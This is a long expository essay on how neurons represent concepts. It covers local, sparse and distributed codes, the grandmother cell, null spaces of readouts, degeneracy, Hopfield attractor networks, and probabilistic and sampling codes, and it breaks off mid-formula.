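# Distributed and localist representation of concepts: whether recalling a thought returns the same neuron states

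## Local, sparse and distributed codes

Researchers in neuroscience, psychology and AI have long disagreed about how the activity of neurons, biological or simulated, represents a concept. For example, must the same neurons do the same thing each time you think of your grandmother? If the brain reserves certain neurons for her, presumably they must. If the thought of her is instead a property of a whole population of neurons, the way an average is a property of a list of numbers, it might return while the individual neurons are in different states.

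A *neuron state* is the activity of one neuron at one moment. In a brain, this is a firing rate, the number of electrical pulses per second. In an artificial network, a program made of simple units with weighted connections between them, it is a number called the activation value. The *population state* is the vector h = (h₁, h₂, …, h_N) of all the neuron states at one moment. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, course notes on AI models, recommends studying this vector if information is spread over many neurons, because the separate values may mean little by themselves.

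A *readout* is a rule for extracting a quantity from a population state. The state affects the rest of the network only through the readouts that later stages apply, and an experimenter with electrodes can apply one too. The simplest readout is a weighted sum, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N, often with a threshold, so that a later neuron fires only if the sum is large enough.

### One-to-one and many-to-many

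The standard definitions of local and distributed codes come from Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, a chapter of the book *Parallel Distributed Processing*. In a local representation, the network uses one computing element for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, describe the relation of entities to neurons as one-to-one in a local (or "localist") code and many-to-many in a distributed one.

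A many-to-many code uses many neurons for each item and each neuron for many items. Fifty neurons that all fire for your grandmother and for nothing else meet only the first condition, so they are still a local code. Most localist theories do assume such spare copies, as Plaut and McClelland note, because neurons die. In a *local code*, each item of some stated set therefore has its own neuron or its own dedicated group of neurons. A code is *distributed* only when the neurons that serve one item also serve others.

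In a *sparse code*, each item activates only a small fraction of the neurons. Rolls and Treves (1990) use the term this way in *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*. Their title contrasts "sparse" with "distributed", but a code can be both under the 1986 definitions. For example, if each item activates exactly 5 of 100 neurons, there are 75,287,520 possible sets of active neurons, and each neuron belongs to one in twenty of them. This code is sparse because only 5% of the neurons are active for any one item. It can also be distributed, because if a thousand items are each given a random set, each neuron serves about fifty items on average.

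Distributed representation is consistent with the evidence that different regions of the brain do different jobs. Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for very different kinds of thing, such as mental images and sentence structures, with overlapping patterns inside each module. They called such representations "local at a global scale but global at a local scale".

### Where the grandmother cell came from

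The extreme form of a local code is nicknamed the "grandmother cell", and *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces its history. In 1967, before the nickname was coined, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski seriously proposed that single neurons respond to complex things such as faces, hands, emotional expressions and places. He called them gnostic neurons and supposed that they cluster in "gnostic fields" of the cortex. Damage to one field would then destroy a person's ability to recognise one category of thing.

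Jerry Lettvin, who did not know of Konorski's proposal, introduced the name "grandmother cell" around 1969 in a course at MIT. He told his students a tall story about a neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether in a photograph, in a caricature or upside down. The surgeon removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy wakes up remembering the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them. He still understands what a mother is in general but cannot remember his own. Akakhievitch then begins studying grandmother cells.

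Gross regards gnostic neurons and grandmother cells as virtually the same idea. Barwich (2019), in *The Value of Failure in Science*, disagrees, and complains that nobody ever specified whether a grandmother cell was meant to represent *my* grandmother or *a* grandmother, or whether it represented only her face or also her voice and the smell of her house. The term still spread through the textbooks, mostly as a position to argue against, until recordings from human patients revealed the "Jennifer Aniston neurons". Their discoverers describe the revived debate in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*.

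### Four codes for a green square

In 1989 Thorpe devised a small example that illustrates the alternatives. *Distributed Representations* (2023), an informal note by Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, retells it, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a version with specific numbers. There are four colours and four shapes, so sixteen possible items, and every neuron is either on or off.

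| Thorpe's name for the code | What is on for a green square | Neurons needed for sixteen items |
|---|---|---|
| Local | The one "green square" neuron | 16 |
| Semi-local | The "green" neuron and the "square" neuron | 8 |
| Semi-distributed | Neurons A and B (together: green), D and E (together: square) | Fewer than 8 |
| Highly distributed (dense) | An arbitrary pattern, say on-off-on-on | 4 |

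The local code needs a neuron for every combination of colour and shape, the semi-local code needs one for every colour and one for every shape, and the dense code needs only enough neurons to give each item a different on-off pattern (four neurons have 2⁴ = 16 patterns). With a hundred colours and a hundred shapes, the three codes need 10,000, 200 and 14 neurons respectively. The semi-distributed code uses fewer neurons than the semi-local one because a neuron such as A helps to mark both green and another colour.

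In the dense code, no single neuron stands for "green" or "square". The patterns for a red square and a green square need not be similar, and an observer who sees that one neuron is on can infer almost nothing without knowing the states of the other three.

Saving neurons has a price, and it shows up at the readout. Suppose a later neuron should fire for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With a local code this is trivial: give positive weights to the two wanted neurons and none to the rest. With separate colour and shape neurons no choice of weights will do it. The weights would have to satisfy

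- black + circle > threshold and white + triangle > threshold,
- black + triangle ≤ threshold and white + circle ≤ threshold.

The totals of the two lines contain the same four weights, so one total cannot be above twice the threshold while the other is at or below it. A second difficulty appears when two objects are present at once, because a green square with a red circle turns on the same four neurons as a red square with a green circle. Hinton and colleagues described both difficulties, using dots on a plane instead of coloured shapes, and called them the binding problem, meaning that the representation does not specify what goes with what.

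They also showed how a distributed code can gain precision from imprecise neurons. Suppose a network uses n neurons to mark the position of a dot on a plane. If each neuron covers its own small tile, accuracy grows only with the square root of n. If the neurons instead cover large, overlapping circles of radius r, accuracy grows in proportion to n × r, because a moving dot crosses more boundaries and each crossing changes the set of active neurons. This *coarse coding* works only when the dots are few and well separated. When many fall within the same circle, the pattern of active neurons no longer distinguishes different arrangements.

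Olah argues against placing Thorpe's codes on a single scale from local to distributed, because the semi-local code saves neurons through composition, while the dense code does so through superposition. An earlier psychology commentary, *Local versus distributed* (2005), had called the terms "local" and "distributed" a poor description of neural coding.

### Local relative to what?

The semi-local code in the table is one-to-one for colours, since green has its own neuron. It is many-to-many for coloured shapes, because two neurons together represent a green square and each also helps represent other items. Whether the code is local therefore depends on the set of items being represented.

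Plaut and McClelland use the 1981 interactive activation model of reading to show that a code is local or distributed only relative to the items it represents. The model's bottom layer has units for the strokes of letters, its middle layer has one unit for each letter at each position, and its top layer has one unit for each word. The word "time" turns on four letter units, and the unit for an initial "t" also comes on for "town" and "take". The same letter layer is therefore local for letters and distributed for words. A claim that a brain area or a layer of a network "uses a local code" is incomplete unless it names the items.

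Even with the items fixed, activity alone can be a poor guide to whether a code is local or distributed. In the same model, the input "blur" strongly activates its own unit and partly activates the unit for "blue" because the words look alike. An experimenter recording from those units would see several units active for one word and one unit active for several words, as in a distributed code.

### Activity and connections

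Plaut and McClelland therefore separate the activity that a stimulus evokes from the knowledge that produces it, which is stored in the strengths of the connections. If someone deletes the single unit for "time" from the reading model, the model no longer recognizes "time" as a word, much as Portnoy lost the concept of his mother, even though the letter units still respond to the string. In this case the knowledge is in one place, while the activity at the letter level is spread over several units.

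In the networks that Hinton and colleagues had in mind, learning stores an item by changing a great many connections very slightly, until a certain pattern of activity becomes stable, meaning that the network settles into it from nearby patterns. To recall the item, a cue switches on part of the pattern and the connections fill in the rest. Only the connections persist between recalls, and since each of them helps to store many patterns, no memory has a location of its own. Recall on this account is a reconstruction, and the same process that returns a genuine memory can also produce a plausible pattern that the network never stored.

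### Three meanings of "the same neural state"

The question about your grandmother is whether the same neural state returns. "Same" can mean at least three things: the same neurons are active, the same pattern of activity is present (each neuron at the same level as before), or the readout gives the same value. A made-up population of four neurons shows how these meanings differ. The numbers are firing rates, and the readout is their unweighted sum.

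| Day | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Tuesday | 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| Thursday | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

On Monday and Tuesday, the same neurons are active and the readout is the same, but the pattern differs. On Wednesday, none of the neurons that were active on Monday are active, yet the readout is still 16. On Thursday, Monday's neurons are active again, but the readout has changed. If the whole pattern recurs exactly, the same neurons are active and any fixed readout must give the same value, but the pattern may not have recurred even when both of these hold.

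Real neurons are too noisy for two patterns to be expected to match exactly, so experimenters usually measure how similar the patterns are. One common measure is the correlation between the two vectors, which is 1 when their values rise and fall together perfectly from neuron to neuron. Monday's pattern correlates with Tuesday's at 0.78 and with Thursday's at 0.91. Thursday's is therefore the closer match by this measure, although only Tuesday's gives the same sum. The first meaning also depends on a choice made by the experimenter, because most neurons fire a little all the time and a neuron counts as active only above some chosen rate.

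The third meaning requires a specified readout. If the later stage weights neuron 2 twice as heavily as the others, the result is 22 on Monday and 26 on Tuesday, so the two days no longer agree, even though each day's neural activity is the same as before.

For a grandmother cell in the strictest sense, a single neuron with a readout that depends on it alone, the three meanings are nearly the same, because all that matters is whether the neuron fires at its usual rate. In a distributed code the meanings can differ, but they do not have to. Although the stable patterns of 1986 are distributed, remembering something twice means, on that theory, settling into the same pattern twice, with each neuron at roughly the level it had before. The fact that a concept is spread over many neurons therefore does not by itself show that those neurons can be in different states when the thought returns. Showing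 that also requires the claim that the concept is less specific than the pattern, so that many different patterns can share it.

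## The argument that one thought can use different neurons

The claim that a concept is less specific than any one pattern of activity is the first premise of a longer argument:

1. A population state is a case of a given concept because some *population statistic*, a quantity computed from the states of many neurons, has a certain value.
2. Many different population states give the statistic that value.
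3. Nothing forces the network back to the same one of these states each time.
4. Later stages of the network respond only to the value.

Therefore the same thought can recur while the individual neurons are in different states.

The statistic might be an average, a weighted sum or a list of several weighted sums. A single number probably isn't enough to represent most concepts. *Neural Population Dynamics and Cognitive Function* (2020), a review of distributed models of the mind, divides the concept of a dog into what dogs look like, how their fur feels, how they sound and smell, what they do, how we feel about them and the words for them. Different networks represent these components, so a thought of a dog would need suitable values for several statistics at once.

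Recordings alone cannot settle whether a concept is a statistic, because the answer depends partly on what it means for a brain state to represent something. Many states share one value of the statistic as a matter of arithmetic. It is an empirical question whether the network returns to the same state, and whether anything downstream responds to more than the value, and the answers may differ between brain areas. The fourth premise matters because two states with the same value but different effects on speech, memory and action would be hard to count as the same thought.

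### Many states with one value

Suppose four neurons connect to a later one, and the first two excite it while the other two inhibit it. The readout is x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, and the concept is present when this equals 2. The states (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0) both qualify, although they have no active neuron in common. The states (3, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 4, 4) also qualify.

The second state is the first plus (−2, 2, 0, 0), which doesn't change the readout. The *null space* of a linear readout is the set of all changes to the state that leave the readout the same. Here it contains every change (d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄) for which d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄. You can choose three of these numbers freely and the equation fixes the fourth, so the null space has three dimensions.

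Each linear readout adds an equation that removes at most one dimension, so N neurons with k linear readouts have a null space of at least N − k dimensions. For example, a thousand neurons with ten readouts have a null space of at least 990 dimensions. The null space is larger if some readouts are linear combinations of others.

Real neurons have less freedom than this because their firing rates cannot be negative. An unweighted sum, for example, equals 0 only when every neuron is silent. There may also be many readouts. A population in the brain can send connections to as many neurons as it contains, and if each of those neurons computed an independent sum, the null space could shrink to nothing. The second premise is therefore safest when the later neurons compute similar sums or respond the same way despite small differences. For example, a neuron that fires whenever its input reaches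 a threshold of 2 may respond the same way to 2 and 2.5.

### Two recalls with ten neurons in common

I chose nothing special about the size of that example, and a larger population can reach different states by chance alone.

Suppose 1,000 neurons are each either on or off. When a person thinks of concept A, each neuron fires independently with probability 0.1. For concept B, the probability is 0.2. The population statistic is the number of active neurons.

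Each recall of A activates about 100 neurons. A given neuron is active in two separate recalls of A with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the two recalls share only about 10 neurons. A recall of A and a recall of B share about 20. Judged by which neurons are active, a recall of A therefore looks more like a recall of B than like another recall of A. Correlating the patterns does not show which recalls are of the same thought either, because every neuron has the same chance of firing and the expected correlation between any two recalls is zero.

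The count, however, easily separates the two concepts. For A it averages 100, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.5, and for B it averages 200, with a standard deviation of 12.6. If a later neuron had equal weights and a threshold of 143, the threshold would be about 4.5 standard deviations from each average, and the neuron would confuse A with B less than once in 10,000 recalls. An experimenter who recorded one neuron would learn almost nothing, because it is only twice as likely to fire for B as for A.

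### Few concepts and shared noise

This code can represent few concepts. The count must lie between 0 and 1,000, and each concept needs a band wide enough for the count's random variation. About a dozen bands fit if neighboring bands are separated by the same margin as A and B. Quadrupling the number of neurons, N, would only double the number of bands, because the range of the count grows in proportion to N while its random variation grows in proportion to √N.

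A code that uses more statistics can represent more concepts. Suppose the thousand neurons form ten groups of 100, each with its own count, and that a concept sets the average number of active neurons in each group to 0, 25, 75 or 100. These levels are even easier to tell apart than A and B, and ten groups allow 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. But which neurons fire now matters much more. Two recalls of the same concept share, on average, about 400 of their 500 or so active neurons, so an experimenter would see mostly the same neurons each time. Recalls of two unrelated concepts share about 250. Other designs would give other figures, but the near-total turnover in the first example depended on a code that could hold only a dozen concepts.

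It also depended on the neurons being independent. Let s² be the variance of each neuron's activity and c the correlation between any two neurons. In the variance of the sum, each of the N neurons contributes s² and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs contributes cs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

(s²/N)(1 + (N − 1)c)

If c is zero, this shrinks towards zero as the population grows. If c is positive, it levels off at cs², and adding more neurons then reduces it very little. With a correlation of 0.01, averaging over a population of any size reduces the noise no more than averaging over 100 independent neurons. At that correlation, the standard deviations in the example rise from 9.5 and 12.6 to about 31 and 42. If the counts are roughly bell-shaped, even the best threshold gives the wrong concept in about 9% of recalls.

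A readout with negative weights can remove some of this noise. If all four neurons in the small example rise by 1, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ stays the same, because (1, 1, 1, 1) lies in its null space. But no weighting can remove shared noise that changes the population in exactly the way a change of concept would.

### How freely the activity varies

Experimenters rarely know a brain's readout, so they cannot say which population states are equivalent. In *Constraints on neural redundancy*, Hennig, Golub and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by building the readout themselves. They implanted electrodes in the primary motor cortex of three rhesus monkeys and used a rule to convert the activity of 85 to 94 recorded units into the horizontal and vertical speed of a cursor on a screen. The monkeys learned to move the cursor by changing their neural activity.

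With about 90 units and two readouts, the null space should have about 88 dimensions. But units in motor cortex tend to rise and fall together, and earlier work indicated that their activity cannot easily leave a much smaller space that contains the largest shared changes. Hennig and colleagues used a ten-dimensional space of this kind. Activity along two of the dimensions moved the cursor ("output-potent"), while activity along the other eight did not ("output-null").

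They then asked what determines the activity in those eight dimensions. One hypothesis was that the brain saves energy by using the pattern with the fewest spikes for each movement. Its predictions differed from the observed activity by 73%, where 0% is a perfect match and 100% a complete mismatch. Another hypothesis was that output-null activity varies independently of the movement because it has no effect on the cursor. This also failed, because the output-null activity was coupled to the output-potent activity so closely that the researchers could use data from one cursor rule to accurately predict the activity under another.

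This weakens the third premise without refuting it. The monkeys still produced a range of patterns while the cursor moved in any one direction, so they did not have to return to a single state. But the range was narrower than was mathematically possible, and it depended on the movement. The experiment also tested cursor control rather than thinking about a concept, and the neurons were connected to targets in the brain and spinal cord as well as to the cursor.

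In the model of movement in *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation*, neural activity before a reach has to be right only in the dimensions that affect the movement, and can vary in the others. Which acceptable state the model ends up in depends on how long it has to prepare and on its activity before preparation began. A network of this kind could therefore produce the same reach from different starting states just because its recent activity differed. Networks that settle into stable patterns, like those of 1986, can vary much less in this way.

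### Activity that makes no difference yet

Motor cortex also provides a test of the fourth premise. Its neurons become active well before a reach, while the arm is still. The standard explanation had been that this preparatory activity is a weaker version of the activity during movement, too weak to activate the muscles. According to another hypothesis, the changes in activity cancel out in the weighted sums that reach the muscles, so the brain can prepare a movement in the null space without starting it. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, a commentary on this hypothesis, Lebedev (2017) objects that it appears to contradict some earlier results.

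Even if the hypothesis is correct, output-null activity has consequences. *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024), a review of this research, describes it as essential to the overall computation although it does not drive movement directly. Two states of motor cortex may have the same effect on the muscles now but different effects on its own activity a moment later. A null space is always defined relative to a particular set of readouts, and the connections within a population are also readouts.

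A similar difficulty arises in perception, for example when someone has to judge an object's colour and ignore its orientation. Hennig and colleagues count the patterns for one colour at different orientations as redundant, because they have the same effect on the judgement. But the differences between those patterns still carry information about orientation, which another readout could extract.

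The same could be true of thoughts about your grandmother. If you think of her in her kitchen on Monday and in her garden on Wednesday, the states of some neurons should differ because the thoughts differ. This supports a weaker version of the conclusion, that neuron states can differ when one concept recurs in different thoughts. The stronger version is that they can differ even when the whole thought is the same. This requires that the difference between the two states not affect any readout that matters to the thought, including readouts within the population itself.

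### Barrett and degeneracy

The psychologist and neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett defends a version of the bolder claim. On her drive to work, she passes a billboard with a photograph of a baby orangutan, and she feels happy and smiles every time she sees it. She writes that the feeling is always the same, but the neurons that create it can be completely different. In *Conceptual similarity in the brain*, an online note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she states the general principle that instances of a concept "must be separable, not separate". Different instances do not need their own areas of the brain, as long as the brain can tell them apart. The recalls of A and B above are separable in this sense, because a count distinguishes them even though they use the same thousand neurons.

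Barrett calls this *degeneracy*. Edelman and Gally (2001), in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They argue that it exists throughout biology. A standard example is the genetic code, in which several different three-letter DNA sequences specify the same amino acid. Edelman later extended the idea to the brain. According to Barrett's summary of his theory, each mental event has many possible neural representations, and the brain selects one of them in a way similar to natural selection.

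Barrett (2017), in *Degeneracy*, claims that a neuron can do more than one thing, so many combinations of neurons can produce a given mental event. Degeneracy does not mean that any neuron can do any job, an idea she calls "equipotentiality" and considers highly doubtful.

She makes the claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the billboard example, the neurons "can be completely different". In *Conceptual similarity*, another of the notes, a baby nurses twice in one day, and the baby's brain forms two instances of the concept "Mother" using groups of neurons that are similar but not identical. A code in which most of the same neurons are active again would be consistent with the nursing example but not with the billboard example.

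Much of the evidence for degeneracy does not test whether one person uses different neurons when having the same thought twice. Barrett's best-known example is a pair of identical twins who both lost the amygdala, a region important for emotion, to a genetic disease. One twin has unusual difficulty feeling fear and recognising it in others, while the other has a normal emotional life. This is good evidence that a brain can produce fear without an amygdala, but it does not show that a healthy brain uses different neurons from one instance of fear to the next.

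*Improving the study of brain-behavior relationships by revisiting basic assumptions* (Westlin, Theriault and colleagues, including Barrett, 2023) collects evidence from brain imaging. In one study, volunteers watched videos meant to provoke anger, disgust or a sense of loss, and a pattern-finding algorithm identified several patterns of brain activity within each category. In another, pleasant instances of fear had different patterns from unpleasant ones. These results are evidence against each emotion having a single brain pattern. But a pleasant fright and an unpleasant one are different experiences, so the results support only the modest version of the conclusion.

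Imaging is also a coarse way to study neurons because it measures activity in voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many neurons. Barrett herself warns that different sets of neurons can produce the same change in a voxel. Two thoughts may therefore produce identical images while using entirely different neurons, so comparing images cannot show how many neurons the thoughts share.

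The word "degeneracy" also covers cases where different parts produce the same activity, which is nearly the reverse of the case at issue. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* illustrates degeneracy with Eve Marder's work on the pyloric network, a small circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crustaceans. Two simulated versions of the circuit have completely different ion channels (the pores that control a neuron's electrical activity) and different connections, yet they fire in the same pattern. The argument about thoughts instead claims that different activity has the same effect, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

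Degeneracy also does not specify what two combinations of neurons have in common when they produce the same feeling. One possible answer, from the first premise, is that they have the same value of a population statistic.

### Distributed and variable are different things

Both distributed and local codes can satisfy the four premises. For example, a brain could have a large pool of grandmother cells, any few of which can fire to produce the thought of one's grandmother. Every neuron in the pool would serve only that concept, but different ones may fire on different occasions. Whether a concept has its own neurons is therefore a separate question from whether the same neurons fire each time.

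| | The same neurons fire each time | Different neurons fire at different times |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons | A single grandmother cell | A pool of interchangeable grandmother cells, any few of which may fire |
| Shared neurons | A distributed pattern that returns exactly | A distributed code whose pattern varies while its statistic stays the same |

Lettvin's surgeon found some 18,000 mother cells. If any 50 of them were enough for the thought of a mother, two random sets of 50 would have no neurons in common about 87% of the time. An experimenter could therefore find completely different neurons active on two occasions even though the code was not distributed. To tell whether it was, the experimenter would have to test whether the same neurons also respond to other things.

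### What stays fixed

Whether two different states give the readout x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ the same value depends on its weights. If the connection from the second neuron changed from excitatory to inhibitory, its weight would go from +1 to −1. The state (0, 2, 0, 0) would then give −2 instead of 2, and the thought would be lost even though every neuron was in the same state as before. The weights belong to particular connections between particular neurons, so a localist can reply that the concept does have a fixed place, in those connections.

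The localist can also point to whatever receives the sum. If a single later neuron fires only when the sum has the value that represents your grandmother, that neuron is a grandmother cell, and the changing activity before it is only its input. Replacing this neuron with a distributed population does not entirely remove the problem. If that population responds only to the value, as the fourth premise requires, equal values should put it in the same state each time, unless noise or other inputs intervene. So for the neurons to differ at every stage, each stage needs its own source of variation.

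The reply about connections is correct, but it supports localism less than it may seem to, because a fixed connection need not be dedicated to one concept. In the four-neuron example, the value 2 could stand for one concept and −2 for another, and the same four connections would serve both. The weights could even change without loss of the concept if the activity changed to match, for example if the second and third neurons exchanged both their weights and their firing rates. Long-term recordings could test whether brains make such compensating changes over days or weeks.

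The argument shows that having the same thought again doesn't prove that the same neurons are active again. If a population has fewer independent readouts than neurons, and its firing rates can rise or fall, other states would have the same effect on everything that receives those readouts. This doesn't establish how often a brain uses these other states, or how much they differ from one recall to the next.

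## Which property of a population could be the concept

A weighted sum is the simplest property a population can have. A concept might instead be a stable state the network settles into, a probability distribution from which its momentary states are drawn, or a set of distances between the state for one thing and the states for others. These options differ in what can change from one recall to the next, so the rest of the argument depends on which is right.

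### Settling into a stored pattern

The best-known model of a network that settles is described in the physicist John Hopfield's *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). Its neurons are either on or off and are connected to one another. At random times, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, then switches on if the total is above its threshold and off if the total is below it.

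Let sᵢ be +1 when neuron i is on and −1 when it is off (Hopfield mostly used 0 for off), and let Tᵢⱼ be the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. With a threshold of zero, the update rule is:

- sᵢ becomes +1 if Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ > 0
- sᵢ becomes −1 if Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ < 0

Storing a pattern means adding the product sᵢsⱼ to the connection between each pair of neurons. A pair with the same value in the pattern gets a more excitatory connection, and a pair with opposite values gets a more inhibitory one. Here are two patterns for eight neurons, with a damaged version of the first:

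| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| Pattern B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| Damaged cue for A | − | + | − | + | − | − | − | − |

Neurons 1 and 2 match in both patterns, so the strength of their connection is 1 + 1 = 2. Neurons 1 and 7 differ in both, which gives −2. Neurons 1 and 3 match in A but differ in B, which gives 1 − 1 = 0. Every connection strength is a sum over both patterns, so no connection belongs to A or B alone.

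In the damaged cue, neurons 1 and 3 are off when they should be on. Neuron 1 has nonzero connections to neurons 2, 7 and 8, and its input is 2(+1) − 2(−1) − 2(−1) = 6, so it turns on. Neuron 3 gets the same total from neurons 4, 5 and 6 and also turns on. The other six neurons have inputs that match their current states. The network is now in pattern A and stays there.

Hopfield showed that a network like this must stop somewhere if each connection is equally strong in both directions. He defined an energy for each state:

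E = −½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ Tᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

When neuron i changes by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼsⱼ. A neuron only changes in the direction of its input, so Δsᵢ and the sum have the same sign and the energy falls. It can't fall forever, because the network has a finite number of states. In the example, the energy is 0 for the damaged cue, −12 after one correction and −24 after both.

Pattern A is an *attractor*. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines an attractor as a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. If tomorrow's cue has errors in neurons 6 and 8 instead of 1 and 3, the network still ends up in exactly the same state. This is a counterexample to the third premise, that nothing forces the network back to the same state each time. The code is distributed, since the patterns share neurons and connections, but every successful recall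 returns each neuron to the same state. In the earlier example with 1,000 randomly firing neurons, recalls differed because nothing pulled the neurons towards a particular pattern.

Recall in these networks can fail, but the network still settles into a stable state, so a slightly wrong memory tends to be wrong in the same way next time. With 100 neurons and five random patterns, Hopfield found that the stored patterns were almost always stable. With fifteen patterns, about half moved to stable states with fewer than five wrong neurons, and the rest ended up in quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Patterns that are too alike also interfere with each other. Two that differed in 30 of the 100 neurons were usually both stable, while two that differed in only 10 often fused.

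### Attractors with room inside them

An attractor can also contain more than one state. Hopfield simulated 30 neurons with random connections that could have different strengths in the two directions. Most runs ended in a stable state and a few alternated between two states, but some wandered chaotically among states close to one particular state. By his measure, the wandering covered the equivalent of about 25 equally likely states. The network stored no memories, but a concept could in principle be a region like this, which the network can move around in but is unlikely to leave.

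Some networks have a continuous line, ring or surface of stable states. Khona and Fiete call the rodent head-direction system, which tracks which way the animal is facing, arguably the most compelling example in the brain. The states of its several thousand neurons form a ring, with one position for each direction. Activity that leaves the ring returns to it, and the ring is the same during waking and REM sleep.

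A network like this corrects noise that pushes its state off the ring, but not noise that moves the state along it. If the surface has K dimensions and the N neurons have independent noise, only about √(K/N) of the noise remains. For a ring (K = 1) in 2,500 neurons, that is 2%. The connections suppress variation in every dimension except those K, which is close to the opposite of a null space, whose dimensions are free to vary because a readout ignores them.

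Those K dimensions usually correspond to features of what the population represents. For example, moving along the head-direction ring changes the represented direction. If your concept of your grandmother were a surface of stable states, different positions on it might correspond to different ages or moods. The neurons' states could then differ between two thoughts of her, but only because the thoughts differed too.

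Chaotic recall would do more for the argument. Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel (2021), in *Forgetting leads to chaos in attractor networks*, modelled a network that keeps learning new patterns while old ones fade from its connections. It recalls recent memories as fixed patterns. When it recalls older ones, the neurons never settle, and their firing rates keep fluctuating for as long as the recall lasts. What stays nearly constant in a large network is the overlap with the stored pattern:

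m = (1/N) Σᵢ ηᵢrᵢ

where ηᵢ is neuron i's value in the stored pattern and rᵢ is its current firing rate. This is a weighted sum, so a linear readout can identify the memory throughout. In this model, a memory is an attractor and a population statistic at the same time.

Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues wanted to explain recordings from the prefrontal cortex, where the population code remains stable while an animal holds something in mind, even though neurons fire very irregularly. Their model predicts larger and faster fluctuations for older memories, which experimenters could test.

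Fluctuating rates don't necessarily mean that different neurons are active. In *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks*, Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues (2025) studied a similar network, with a learning rule inferred from recordings in living brains, that also had both fixed and chaotic recall. In the recall states for which they calculated the spread of firing rates, only 3–5% of the neurons firing above half the maximum rate had not fired strongly when the network learned the pattern. Most of the memory's *carriers*, the neurons that respond most to it, therefore stayed the same.

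The model in *Stable memory with unstable synapses* (2018) allows even more to vary. A memory there is a plane in the space of population states, and recall makes the activity oscillate within that plane, so no single pattern is the memory. The individual connections also fluctuate, but a feature of the connections taken together persists (a pair of imaginary eigenvalues of the connection matrix, which produce the oscillation). Recall also affects what the network has stored. In one simulation, one memory degraded and another grew stronger.

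It is unclear which of these models, if any, describes how a brain stores concepts. Khona and Fiete think several brain areas, including the hippocampus and the olfactory system, probably have many separate attractors, but they regard the evidence as less direct than for continuous attractors. These areas look most like "winner-take-all" networks, in which each attractor has its own, largely separate group of neurons. That would be closer to a local code than to Hopfield's overlapping patterns.

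### A concept as a distribution

A blurred figure in a doorway might have a 70% chance of being your grandmother and a 30% chance of being her neighbour. Many researchers describe perception as working out such probabilities, which raises the question of how neurons could represent them.

Hoyer and Hyvärinen, in *Interpreting Neural Response Variability as Monte Carlo Sampling of the Posterior*, proposed that the variability of neurons represents how probable each interpretation is. For example, a population would be in a "grandmother" state about 70% of the time and a "neighbour" state about 30% of the time. Each momentary state is a *sample*, one possible interpretation, and the content is how often each one occurs. Fiser and colleagues developed this *sampling hypothesis* in a 2010 review of perception and learning.

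The neurons' states can therefore change from one moment to the next while what the population represents over a longer period stays the same. The frequency of each state and its interpretation must not change. A single snapshot isn't enough to determine the distribution of states.

This makes sampling slow. Estimating the 70% with a standard error of 5 percentage points takes 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05² = 84 independent samples. At one sample every 20 milliseconds, that is about 1.7 seconds. Hoyer and Hyvärinen also considered a faster version in which many identical neurons sample at the same time, but this needs far more neurons.

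*Probabilistic population codes*, which Ma, Beck and colleagues put forward in 2006, avoid the wait by representing the whole distribution in one population state. As *A probabilistic population code based on neural samples* (2018) describes the contrast, responses in such a code are parameters of the distribution instead of samples from it. In the common linear version, the probability of a possibility s given the population state r is:

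p(s | r) ∝ g(s) exp(h(s) · r)

Here h(s) is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and g(s) is a factor that does not depend on the activity. With two possibilities, this can reduce to a difference between two groups of neurons. Suppose the log odds of grandmother over neighbour are 0.1 times the difference between the number of spikes in group 1 and the number in group 2. Counts of 20 and 12 then give log odds of 0.8, or a probability of about 69% for grandmother, and so do counts of 30 and 22. The activity of the neurons can vary in any way that leaves the weighted sums unchanged, so this candidate is the original one with several sums that together specify a distribution.

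The two hypotheses differ in how neural activity represents certainty. In codes like the one in the example, more activity usually means more certainty. If both counts double, to 40 and 24, the probability rises to 83%. If the neurons are sampling instead, their activity varies less as certainty increases, because fewer interpretations are plausible.

Orbán, Berkes and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex*, tested this in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process images. They modelled an image as

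image = z × (Σᵢ activationᵢ × basisᵢ) + noise

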